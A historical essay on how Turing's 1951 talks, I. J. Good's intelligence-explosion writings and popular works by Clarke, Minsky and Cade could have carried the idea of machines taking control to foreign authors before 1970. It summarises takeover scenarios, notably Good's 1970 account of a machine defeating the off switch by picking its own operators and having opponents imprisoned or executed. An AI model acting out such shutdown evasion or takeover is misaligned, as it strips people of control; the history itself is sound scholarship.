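A story that disputes whether machines can think, such as Anatoly Dneprov's "The Game" of 1961, could have been influenced by Turing, and his conversation test is the most obvious thing to borrow. A scene in which someone questions a machine is weak evidence of his influence, because an author could get that idea from any popular article about computers. A typed conversation in which a machine competes with a hidden human is stronger evidence, and a machine that gets its sums wrong to seem human is stronger still.

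The best clue that a writer drew on Turing's paper may be a mention of telepathy, which few people writing about computers would think of by themselves. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and worried that it would spoil his test. A telepathic man might correctly guess the suits of 130 cards out of 400, while a machine guessing at random would get only about 100 right, so the interrogator could tell them apart. He proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room" to prevent this.

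A machine raised like a child is weaker evidence of Turing's influence, because parents and teachers are familiar to everyone and stories about artificial beings who have to learn about the world are much older than computers. His influence is more likely if the teacher uses rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey spoken or written orders, or if an experimenter tries several child machines and keeps the best.

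Suppose a Moscow magazine had printed a story in 1962 about a computer that passes an oral examination and then takes over the ministry that built it. The author could have got the idea for the examination from Danilov's translation, published two years earlier. The takeover must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a play about robots or the author's own imagination. Evidence that the author owned the translation would make it more likely that Turing inspired the examination, but would have little bearing on where the takeover came from.

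If a foreign author of the 1960s credits Turing with predicting that machines would take control, that prediction is not in the 1950 paper. The author may have read too much into the paper's phrase "commanding position", or followed its bibliography to Butler and confused the two men. The author may also have known some version of the 1951 talks, most likely through the book that Turing's mother published in 1959.

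## Turing's two radio talks of 1951

In or about 1951 Turing gave two short talks that went further than his paper in *Mind*. They are easy to confuse because both are about machines that think, both are connected with the BBC, and Copeland edited both for the same volume in 1999. Only one contains the prediction that machines will take control, and it was also the only one published in a book before 1970.

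### "Can Digital Computers Think?"

The BBC broadcast this talk on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. It aired on the Third Programme, a national radio service for serious music, literature and talks. Allan Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004) lists it as the third of five talks by British computer pioneers. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her biography of Turing, his mother, Sara, calls it the second. She probably forgot the first speaker, Douglas Hartree, since she also leaves him out of her list of participants. Copeland also wrongly calls it the second.

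Most of the talk defends the idea that a computer could be a brain.

1. A digital computer is universal. With the right program, it can do the work of any other machine that takes in data and prints out results.
2. If a brain is a machine of that kind, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain.
3. The computer would need enough storage, probably at least a hundred times as much as the Manchester machine had. Somebody would also have to write the program, and nobody yet knew how.
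4. The programmer would not have to understand how the program produced its results, just as a person can plant a seed without knowing how it germinates.

Turing admits that the second step could fail, citing the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics rules out predicting a brain's behaviour, even in principle. He also considers the objection that brains have free will and computers do not. He answers that a machine only has to appear to have free will, and that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could make its choices unpredictable.

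Turing raises the danger near the end of the talk, after what he calls the rational arguments. Many people, he says, oppose thinking machines simply because they dislike the idea, and he can see why. A machine that thinks might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if we could keep machines in a subservient position, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats could in theory supersede us too, but we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry. Turing thinks the danger from machines is closer and, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which is soon enough to make people anxious.

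This is a takeover warning only by implication. Turing's words "even if we could" imply that people might fail to keep machines subservient, but he doesn't say how. The harm he describes is humiliation, which people would suffer even if the switch worked perfectly. He doesn't develop the point about the switch, but his "strategic moments" come close to the problem Wiener raised nine years later, when he argued that the owners of a fast machine may not know when to switch it off.

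A thousand years is also a very loose limit. Earlier in the talk, Turing repeated, less precisely, his 1950 prediction that machines would do well in typed conversation by the end of the century. In a broadcast discussion in January 1952 he was more cautious, and thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. A listener could not learn from either date when machines might become cleverer than people, or what they would do then.

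### "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"

Turing gave the other talk to The '51 Society, and it is less certain that this one was broadcast. In *The Essential Turing* (2004), Copeland describes the Society as a discussion programme, made by the BBC's Home Service in Manchester, in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. His source was Peter Hilton, a mathematician on the panel, whom he interviewed in 2001. In 1999, however, Copeland had published the text under a title that called it a lecture, as distinct from Turing's "two radio broadcasts". King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescripts, also catalogues *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* as a lecture, from about 1951. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016), Jones omits it from his list of BBC talks on computers and brains whose texts survive. Sara Turing calls the talk of 15 May 1951 her son's first broadcast.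 If she was right, and the BBC also broadcast the talk to the Society, it did so after that date.

In the talk, Turing questions the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He starts with an objection from mathematical logic. Gödel's theorem implies that a machine that never makes mistakes must fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. Turing replies that mathematicians sometimes find new methods only because they risk being wrong, so a thinking machine would have to take the same risk. It would also have to learn from its mistakes, because repeating them would reveal that it was a machine.

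Turing then sketches how a machine might learn. It keeps an indexed record of everything it has heard, said and done. When it has to choose, it looks up what it did in similar situations and whether the results were good or bad, and at first it follows the majority of those results. To take an invented example, if it has brought its queen out early in eight similar chess positions and lost six of the games, it will now try something else. A schoolmaster teaches it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time it learns to recognise signs of his anger, and he no longer needs the pain key.

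Turing also proposed giving each machine a tape of random noughts and ones to influence its choices, so that its education would not completely determine its behaviour. An experimenter could then fix some of the choices by hand. If he fixed ten, about one ordinary machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would make the same ten choices by luck and turn out equally well.

The schoolmaster is not allowed to know in detail how the machine works inside. A mechanic maintains it and may return it to an earlier state if it goes wrong, but he may not teach. Turing separated the two roles to prevent cheating, since a mechanic who also chose the lessons could build the machine up into a form he had planned in advance. As in the 1950 paper, Turing does not treat the teacher's ignorance as a danger.

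Turing waits until the last paragraph to ask what would follow if such machines were possible. He expects great opposition from religion and from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thinks the intellectuals would probably be wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines and keep up with them.

1. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".
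2. The machines would not die.
3. They could talk to one another to sharpen their wits.
4. People should therefore expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, "in the way" that Butler described in *Erewhon*.

Turing says almost nothing to connect the first three steps, which are about ability, to the fourth, which is about power. A machine could be clever, never die and have the company of other clever machines, yet still be under human control. The schoolmaster starts out with a pleasure key and a pain key, and the mechanic can put the machine back to an earlier state. Turing doesn't explain how they lose these means of control, just as he doesn't explain in the other talk why the power switch might not be enough.

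Turing doesn't explain how machines would take over, relying instead on his reference to Butler's *Erewhon*, in which people give way to machines one improvement at a time. If Turing meant "in the way" literally, he was expecting a gradual surrender, though a reader who didn't know *Erewhon* could easily have imagined a revolt.

### Warning, cliché or satire

Copeland did not take these endings very seriously, calling Turing's vision of machines in control "now hackneyed" and no doubt "comic-strip stuff". But he says it shows how well Turing grasped the potential of a universal machine when real computers were tiny and could do only the simplest tasks. A hackneyed plot can still describe something that might happen, and Copeland does not say which step of the argument he thinks is wrong.

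Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads both talks as satire with a serious purpose. He thinks Turing was aiming at people who believed they were naturally superior, above all intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing sincerely believed that machines could one day rival and surpass these people and make their work routine, and he hoped they would. Individuals, rather than large companies or states, would educate the machines, which would therefore help to spread power more widely. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951, which makes it hard to dismiss the talks as a passing joke. He also thinks that Copeland's 2012 biography, which presents Turing's humour as part of his charm, distracts from how Turing used it in public, partly to protect himself.

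There is good evidence that Turing's target was intellectuals. The second talk makes fun of those who fear for their jobs, and in his 1950 paper he had already said that intellectuals were the people most attached to human superiority. One of his opponents, Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, had claimed in a public lecture in 1949 that comparing thought with machines encouraged dangerous political dogmas and eroded religious belief.

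Reading the talk as satire explains its jokes better than its last sentence. The points that machines would not die and could talk to each other have nothing to do with the vanity of professors, and the "we" who should expect to lose control seems to be everyone. Machine control also doesn't look like a wider spread of power, since the professors' power would pass to the machines rather than to the public. Gonçalves could answer that many machines, each with its own teacher, would not act as a single ruler. The talk does give the machine its own schoolmaster, but it also has the machines learning from one another, which would make the schoolmasters matter less.

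Turing was probably teasing his audience and also saying what he expected. He predicted a takeover but did not recommend doing anything about it in either talk, whereas Butler's professor wanted to destroy the machines and Wiener wanted people to check a machine's purpose before starting it. Turing ends the May talk by saying that trying to build a thinking machine should help us find out how we think. Like *Erewhon*, the second talk counts as a takeover warning even if its author was joking.

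### The 1959 printing

Sara Turing included the text of the second talk, with its passage about machines taking control, in her biography *Alan M. Turing*, which the Cambridge firm W. Heffer & Sons published in 1959. Many accounts wrongly say that the passage was unpublished until the 1990s. They usually date the talk's publication to 1996, when the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it, or to Copeland's edition of 1999. Copeland himself cites the 1959 publication in a note to his edition, giving the pages as 128 to 134 and adding that Sara Turing introduced some errors. His next sentence says that the "present edition" first appeared in 1999, which a quick reader could mistake for the date of first publication.

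The book's chapter titles also make the talk easy to miss. The chapter called "Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery" seems the obvious place for it, but takes up only two pages in the 2012 reissue. The talk is seven pages long, so it must be elsewhere, almost certainly in the second part of the book, which has a chapter titled "Computing Machinery".

The errors are worth identifying because a translator would have copied them. One phrase to check is "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". In the typescript that Copeland followed, it is a handwritten addition that somebody copied from Turing's own typescript. If Sara Turing worked from a copy without the addition, her readers learned that people would struggle to keep up with the machines, but not that they would struggle to understand them. King's College also has a carbon copy with pages numbered 96 to 101, which suggests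 that it once belonged to a longer typescript, possibly that of Sara Turing's book.

The May talk was not printed until 1999. Even the 1992 volume of Turing's collected works on machine intelligence omitted it. Before 1999, anyone who had missed both broadcasts needed access to the scripts.

| | "Can Digital Computers Think?" | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 15 May 1951, repeated 3 July | About 1951 |
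| First printed | 1999 | 1959, with errors |
| Later editions | 2004 | 1996, 1999, 2004 |
| In Japanese | Not before 1999 | 1969, if the translation is complete |
| Says machines will take control | No | Yes |

### The Japanese edition of 1969

On 4 March 1969 Sara Turing mentioned in a letter to Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who had taught her son at Cambridge, that the biography was to appear in Japanese. The Tokyo publisher Kodansha brought it out that year as *アラン・チューリング伝*, or "The Life of Alan Turing", in a translation by Watanabe Shigeru and Niwa Fujio, according to the National Diet Library's record. The record gives no month, but the letter suggests that the book came out after the beginning of March.

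The record doesn't list the contents either, so it's unclear whether the translators kept the talk. The Japanese book has 203 pages, and Sara Turing's text fills about 140 in the English reissue, so there was probably room for all of it. But a publisher could have dropped a seven-page talk, or the whole technical part at the end, and still produced a book of about that size. The subtitle, which calls Turing the prophet of the computer, is perhaps a better clue, because a publisher selling him that way had little reason to cut his boldest prediction.

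The talk is probably there. If so, Japanese was the first language, and perhaps the only one, in which people could read Turing's takeover passage in translation before 1970. Someone with access to the National Diet Library's digital copy could check in a few minutes by looking through the last chapters for *エレホン*, the Japanese title of *Erewhon*. Japanese readers could also have followed up that reference, because Butler's novel had been translated by 1952.

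The edition still matters very little for the question of borrowing. It appeared at most ten months before the end of the period, and it can't have influenced anything a Japanese author finished before 1969. No other translation of the biography from those years is known. The Italian one, *Alan Turing. Un ritratto privato*, is priced in euros, so it came out decades later.

### How far the talks could have travelled

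More people heard the May talk than read the 1959 book, but hardly any of them can have been abroad. A typical Third Programme broadcast had about 90,000 listeners in 1949, and according to Jones the figure did not grow over the next few years. Two broadcasts might therefore have reached at most 180,000 people, if nobody listened twice. The service was for listeners in Britain, and reception was poor even in many parts of the country. A writer in Moscow or Tokyo would have needed a listener in England to write to them about the talk.

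That friend might well have left out the danger, because the people whose reactions survive seem to have been interested in other things. Jones found only one review, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly magazine *The Listener* on 24 May 1951. Armstrong kept wanting to put up his hand and ask what Turing meant. He repeated the question where we should be if machines could think, but said that the idea did not frighten him. He objected that it misused the word "think". Someone who knew the talk only from this review would have learned that Turing believed in thinking machines and that some people found them alarming, but nothing about switching off the power or machines superseding us.

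Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who later became a leading computer scientist, wrote Turing a four-page letter after hearing the talk. He called it "most stimulating" and took up its comparison between programming and teaching. Even Jones, who worked from the BBC's transcript, omits the passage about danger from his summary. In his later article he says Wiener was the only broadcaster he knew of who saw that computers might raise social issues. Wiener had spoken on the Third Programme two weeks before Turing, mainly about factories and lost jobs.

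If the second talk went out on the Home Service, it may have had a much larger audience, since the Home Service had 39 per cent of BBC listeners in 1949 and the Third Programme had 1 per cent. But the Home Service also had regional programmes, and one made in Manchester may have gone only to the north of England. No broadcast date or review is known, so there is no evidence that the talk spread through a Home Service broadcast.

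The remaining possible source is Sara Turing's memoir of her son. It was probably on sale by the end of November 1959, since her collection of reviews and cuttings begins on 28 November. The collection runs to December 1960 but fills only 19 sheets. The number of copies Heffer printed is not established. If it printed 1,500 and sold a fifth of them abroad, about 300 left Britain, most of them probably for university libraries. These figures are guesses, but the true number is unlikely to have been many times larger, because Heffer was a local firm and few people had heard of Turing. Reviewers could have spread the idea further, but they would probably have written about Turing's life rather than a talk near the back of the book.

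A foreign author who read English could therefore have read the takeover passage at the end of 1959 at the earliest, and in practice some time in 1960, once a library had bought the book. No one has shown that an author who read only Russian, Polish or Swedish could have read it before 1970. Only the May talk mentions pigs and rats that might supersede us, so their use in a foreign story of the 1960s would suggest a listener in Britain or a coincidence. A story in which machines sharpen their wits by talking to each other would suggest the 1959 book. One in which machines build better machines would suggest neither talk, because Turing's machines learn, practise and converse in these talks but never design their successors.

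## Good's ultraintelligent machine and its popular equivalents

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on German naval ciphers during the war, went further than Turing had in his talks, because he thought machines would eventually design better machines. Foreign authors of the 1960s could have got this idea from Good, but they also had other sources, some much easier to obtain.

### From one machine to an explosion

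*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person, and could design even better machines.
3. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
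4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument works well for the first new machine. If people designed the original as well as they could, a machine that far surpasses them at design should be able to improve on it. But Good does not show that the improvements would continue at the same rate, so his argument does not justify his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In a hypothetical case where each machine is 50 per cent more capable than the one before, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the original. If the gain instead halves each time, from 50 per cent to 25 and then 12.5, no successor will ever be more than 2.4 times as capable.

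Good answered two objections. One came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The other came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He gave no calculation, but perhaps he was assuming that an owner can enlarge a machine but not a brain.

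Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network, a web of simple units modelled on nerve cells and perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. A teacher would train it by reward and punishment, as in Turing's plan for a child machine. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. But most of his 58 pages are about how the brain stores memories and meanings. He discusses the intelligence explosion and its consequences for a page or two near the beginning, and again briefly in his conclusions.

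### How much of the essay is a warning

Good opens the essay by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is nearly the opposite of a warning. He hardly explains the claim, but he says later that such machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men", as well as the social problems the machines themselves would create.

Good also estimated the machine's value. An author named Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this sum a keynes and valued the machine at a million of them, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes (£100 million) to build it. On these figures, even a one in a billion chance of success would justify the expense. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the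 machine might do harm on the same scale. If harm and benefit are equally likely, they cancel out, leaving only the cost, so the calculation favours building the machine only if people already have some reason to expect a good result.

Good comes closest to a warning in his condition that the machine be docile. This implies that it might not be, and that people would then have no control over something much cleverer than they are. Good does not describe how this would happen. He also relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, though they could trust its advice only if it was already docile. An obedient first machine might help people keep its successors obedient, which is a reasonable plan, but Good does not say how to make the first one docile.

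The essay counts as a takeover warning because Good also mentions the possibility that the human race will become redundant, but a reader could easily miss it. In his conclusions, Good repeats the phrase about the last invention but leaves out the condition. A modern reference entry, History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, also quotes the sentence without the condition, whereas the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted Good in *Technological Singularity* (1993). A foreign reviewer who summarised only the conclusions would have described a wonderful machine without mentioning any danger.

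### The blunter version of 1959

Good had already made the same argument in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). Most of the paper is about the perceptron, an early kind of artificial neural network. On the last page, Good discusses what would happen if the research succeeded.

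Good says that once someone has a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Machines will take over every problem in science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. He says this may lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. He thinks the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

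This passage covers both self-improvement and loss of control, and it is much plainer than Good's 1965 essay. It came a year before Wiener gave similar advice in Chicago about a machine's purpose, though Wiener argued for it and Good did not. Good also raised human extinction in print in 1959, contrary to a common account of his place in the history. An example of that account is in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, according to which Vinge drew heavily on Good in 1993 and went further into the consequences, including human extinction.

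Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it approached a critical size, so people would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured research on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1988 counting from his lecture.

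Few foreign authors can have seen any of this. Only the people in the room heard the lecture, and the 1959 text was a 19-page company research report. A computer scientist might have been able to order it, but a novelist was unlikely to have heard of it.

Good may have had the idea of an intelligence explosion even earlier. In 1965 he cited three of his own publications for it, the first of them a 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, the physicist who opened the BBC's series on computers that year. A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early warnings about AI, describes the review as only a hint. Turing's broadcast was also in 1951, and he and Good knew each other well, so either could have got something from the other in conversation.

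Good's most worried text, a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, came too late to influence any foreign story written before 1970. In it, Good considers the suggestion that people should be ready to switch off the power. He answers that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

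### When the essay could be read

Good first presented the material at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in New York in January 1963. He finished a draft of the essay in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The essay appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, an annual for specialists. The university copy and Good's own list of publications date the volume to 1965, but many later authors cite it as 1966. The difference matters only for a foreign work finished in 1965 or 1966. The date stamp in a library's copy could show when readers there first had the book.

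A shorter version of the essay appeared earlier, as a paper by Good on semantics and artificial intelligence in a volume of preprints that the engineers' institute issued for the January 1963 meeting. In his own record of his work, Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003), Good calls the 1965 essay a much expanded version of this paper. If the paper already mentions the intelligence explosion, readers of English could have read about it about two years earlier. The paper is twelve pages long, so this should be easy to check.

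So far, the only evidence that nobody translated the essay on ultraintelligence is that Good noted no translation of it in the same list. He did note translations of several other pieces, including an Italian version of a paper on probability, Spanish and Danish versions of one on fallacies, and a Japanese version of a talk on life outside the Earth. The Japanese version appeared less than three months after a British magazine published the talk on 3 June 1965.

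Good evidently kept track of translations, so the lack of an entry is some evidence that there was none. The evidence is weaker for Russian, because the Soviet Union did not join an international copyright convention until 1973, and until then its publishers could translate a foreign paper without asking or telling the author. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a long specialist essay has a one in five chance of being translated into a given language, and that Good would have heard of and listed 80 per cent of Western translations but only 30 per cent of Soviet ones. The missing entry then lowers the chance of a French or German version to about 5 per cent, but the chance of a Russian one only to about 15 per cent.

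Good's essay has no known translation from before 1970, but a proper search has not yet been done. The Russian, German, French, Italian and Japanese catalogues still need checking, as do foreign books and articles from before 1970 that might cite Good. Soviet abstract journals would be a good place to begin, because even a short summary of the essay could have introduced readers to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

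### The chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*

Good's idea may well have reached German and French readers in another form. In 1962 he edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called partly-baked ideas, and wrote a seven-page chapter for it on the social implications of artificial intelligence. According to the list held at Virginia Tech, Econ in Düsseldorf published a German translation of the anthology in 1965, and Dunod in Paris published a French one in 1967. No library record yet confirms either date.

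The chapter almost certainly describes machines that design better machines, because it is one of the three texts Good cited in 1965 for the intelligence explosion. The title suggests that he also discussed what this would mean for people, but it is unclear whether he mentioned a loss of control. The translations also need checking, because the anthology contains at least 22 pieces by Good alone, and a publisher who wanted a shorter book could have dropped some of them.

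If the German edition includes the chapter, German readers could have read about the intelligence explosion in their own language in 1965, when Good's famous essay had only just appeared in English. A German writer in 1966 could then have got the idea from Good even though the essay had not been translated.

### Self-improvement without the danger

Good's idea has two parts, machines that improve machines and a loss of human control, and either part can spread without the other. Soviet readers seem to have known about the first part early.

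The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" for *Automata Studies*, a collection published in the United States in 1956. A Russian translation of the collection reportedly came out that November, two years before the Russian translation of *Cybernetics*. Ashby treats solving a problem as choosing the right answer from a range of possible ones. A person states what would count as an answer, and the machine runs through possibilities, which may come from a random source, until it finds one that fits.

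For instance, a city might have 20 sets of traffic lights, each with four possible timings, which makes about 1.1 trillion combinations. A planner who tried one a minute would need two million years, while a machine that tried a million a second would finish in less than two weeks. The planner supplies only a test for good traffic, and the machine finds a result he could not have found by searching himself. In this sense the machine amplifies his intelligence, much as a crane amplifies its driver's strength.

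Ashby's amplifier contains neither part of Good's idea. It makes its user more capable, but it does not design a better amplifier, and the user remains in charge. An author who used Ashby's idea, as the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem later did, could easily add both. If an amplifier can choose traffic timings, it might also choose designs for amplifiers, and the planner's test might not express what he wanted. But these additions would be the author's own, so a story about runaway machines is weak evidence that its author had read Ashby.

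John von Neumann came closer to Good's idea. In "The General and Logical Theory of Automata", a lecture he gave in 1948 and published in 1951, he argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it may be able to copy themselves or even build something more complex. Muehlhauser quotes this passage as a forerunner of the intelligence explosion, though von Neumann saw no threat in it. The lecture is the supplement to the 1960 Russian edition of Turing's paper. Unless the editors shortened it, Soviet readers could find both a thinking machine and a machine that builds a more complex one in the same small book, at least five years before Good's essay.

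The word "explosion" is also less useful for tracing Good's influence because von Neumann had used the image before him. In lectures given in 1949 but not published until 1966, von Neumann said that machines building other machines could become explosive above a "critical size". Turing compared minds to an atomic pile in 1950, and Good used both "explosion" and "critical size" in 1959. Three mathematicians chose the same image in the years after Hiroshima, so a foreign author could easily have chosen it without reading Good.

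### Clarke, Minsky and other popular routes

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction author, reached far more people than Good. In "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of his non-fiction book *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he says plainly that machines are going to take over. He thinks that early tools turned apes into humans, and that the tools humans have now invented will be their successors. He repeats Wiener's argument that fast machines could escape human control. He also imagines computers that start out simple and grow their own circuits. This is a kind of self-improvement, but not a series of machines in which each designs the next.

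Clarke considers it absurd to suppose that intelligent machines must be hostile, and he sees no reason for regret if they replace us, since no species lasts for ever. His text still counts as a takeover warning, as Butler's does.

The German edition is almost certainly *Im höchsten Grade phantastisch* ("Fantastic in the Highest Degree"), also from Econ. Author Wars describes a second printing in 1964 of the 6th to 16th thousand copies, so the first must have been about 5,000. By January 1967 a fourth printing had brought the total to 22,000. According to Author Wars, neither the German national library nor the international catalogue OCLC has an entry for that fourth printing. French and Russian translations of Clarke's book reportedly appeared in 1964 and 1966. Each translation still needs to be checked to confirm that it includes the chapter.

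Wiener's 1960 essay has no known translation from the 1960s, but Clarke used its argument about speed, so people who read only German could have found that argument in Clarke's popular book by 1964.

The closest popular equivalent to Good's essay was "Artificial Intelligence", an article by Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. Most of it describes programs that already worked, such as one that solved the geometrical puzzles in intelligence tests and another that solved algebra problems stated in ordinary English. At the end, Minsky says that a rapid evolution will begin once programs can really improve themselves. He thinks it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He adds that the presence of superior minds would change human life completely, whether or not people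 could keep some control over them.

Minsky's article discusses self-improvement and briefly raises the loss of control as an open question. Like Good, Minsky doesn't explain how control would be lost. *Scientific American* had no foreign-language edition in 1966, but its publishers reprinted the article that year in a book called *Information*, and German and Russian translations reportedly appeared by 1968. Those would have been early enough to influence a novel of 1969, but not most of the decade's fiction.

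Another British text from 1966 describes humans losing control to a computer, but not a computer that improves itself. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, C. Maxwell Cade predicts that a government with a superhuman computer will want its advice on national policy. The advice will be poor if the government limits what the computer may know, but without those limits the government has in effect handed over the country. Cade argues that a state that does this will soon dominate the rest, so the others must surrender to machines of their own or be ruled by those who have. Butler described the same competitive pressure among manufacturers. No translation of Cade's text is known.

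Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) records that Good also went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Stanley Kubrick on the science in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the best-known story of a disobedient computer. The film reached cinemas in Japan and much of Western Europe in 1968. Audiences saw a loss of control, because the computer, HAL, kills most of a spaceship's crew, but HAL never designs a better machine. Beebe (2026), in a bibliography of Good's work, says that Clarke's novel of the same title cites the 1965 essay. The novel instead names Minsky and Good as scientists who, in an imagined 1980s, show how neural networks can generate themselves. Readers would have learned nothing there about an intelligence explosion.

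The table leaves out *2001*, which came too late to influence much before 1970.

| Text | First printed | Machines improve machines | People lose control | Translations before 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's lecture | 1951 | Yes | No | Russian 1960 |
| Ashby's amplifier | 1956 | No | No | Russian 1956 (reported) |
| Good's IBM report | 1959 | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Good's anthology chapter | 1962 | Almost certainly | Not established | German 1965, French 1967, if included |
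| Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* | 1962 | In part | Yes | German by 1964, French 1964 and Russian 1966 (reported) |
| Good's essay | 1965 or 1966 | Yes | Implied by a condition | None known |
| Minsky's article | 1966 | Yes | Raised briefly | German and Russian by 1968 (reported) |
| Cade's prediction | 1966 | No | Yes | None known |

A foreign author could have combined the two parts without reading any of these texts. Good remarked in 1965 that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point, which implies that science fiction writers did. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution," published in an American magazine in 1932, machines design their own superiors. A Soviet writer in 1961 could have taken the better machine from von Neumann and the revolt from Čapek. To connect a foreign text with Good, a historian would need a more specific match, such as the phrase about the last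 invention, or a machine whose makers have to ask it how to keep it under control.

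## Abe Kōbō and Anatoly Dneprov: two cases dated against translations

In 1958 Abe Kōbō, a novelist in Tokyo, and Anatoly Dneprov, a physicist in Moscow, published stories about machines that defeat the people who build them. By the end of that year, both men could have read at least some of Wiener's work in their own languages. Turing's warning was still unpublished, and Good had published only a hint about machines that design better machines.

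### A machine that knows what its maker will do

Abe Kōbō (1924–1993), an avant-garde writer with a medical degree, published *Inter Ice Age 4* in the monthly *Sekai* from July 1958 to March 1959, and as a book in July 1959. It begins with the Soviet Union unveiling a forecasting computer called Moscow-1. In the Hungarian translation, *A negyedik jégkorszak* (1969), Moscow sends Japan forecasts of its bank accounts, unpaid bills and retail prices, which prove exactly right. According to a note, the machine could also predict share prices, but Moscow is withholding these forecasts to avoid causing economic trouble.

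Katsumi, a programming expert, builds a Japanese rival. He and his assistants feed it data until one part is full, after which that part can write its own programs. Then Moscow-2 predicts that the future belongs to communism. The American government protests that leaving such questions to machines denies human values, and Japanese officials forbid Katsumi to switch on his machine without a committee's permission. Since he may no longer make political forecasts, he decides to forecast the life of one ordinary man.

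Someone kills the man before the experiment can begin. Katsumi connects the dead man's brain to the machine to recover his last memories. This leads him to a secret organisation that obtains foetuses from abortions, including Katsumi's wife's, and raises them with gills. The machine has predicted that the sea will cover the land and, correctly, that Katsumi will be unable to accept this future. As Xie Fang summarises the ending in *The Memory and Manchuria in Abe Kōbō's novel Inter Ice Age 4*, a killer hired by the future Katsumi murders the present one.

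The future Katsumi is the machine's model of Katsumi, and it talks to him in his own recorded voice. Nagano Hiroshi quotes its main speech in *Notes on Abe Kōbō's "Inter Ice Age 4"*. The model says it is only a tape, with no body or consciousness, but that it knows his thoughts in advance. It adds that however freely he tries to behave, he cannot take one step outside the program it already contains.

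The novel counts as a takeover warning, although people do all the killing. Katsumi's assistants have known the forecast for some time and act on it. One of them, Wada, points out that the machine can answer only the questions people ask it. Nakano Kazunori, a scholar whom Xie quotes, concludes that a forecast has power over people only when somebody uses it, so the power belongs to whoever controls the machine. Nagano thinks the machine has more power than that, because it has also predicted what the assistants will ask and do, which makes them little more than programs it runs. Nakano's reading is much closer to the view of Wiener, who feared the owners of a governing machine more than the machine itself.

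### What Abe could have read by May 1958

Japanese monthlies usually go on sale the month before their cover date, so Abe must have finished the first instalment by about May 1958 and the last by about January 1959.

| English-language text | In Japanese | Available for the first instalment? |
|---|---|---|
| Butler's *Erewhon* | 1952 at the latest | Yes |
| Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1954 (reported) | Yes, for about four years |
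| Wiener's *Cybernetics*, 1948 text | 1957 (reported) | Yes, for 5 to 16 months |
| Turing's 1950 paper | None confirmed before 1970 | No |
| Wiener's 1961 chapter on learning machines | 1962 (reported) | No |
| Asimov's *I, Robot* | 1963 | No |

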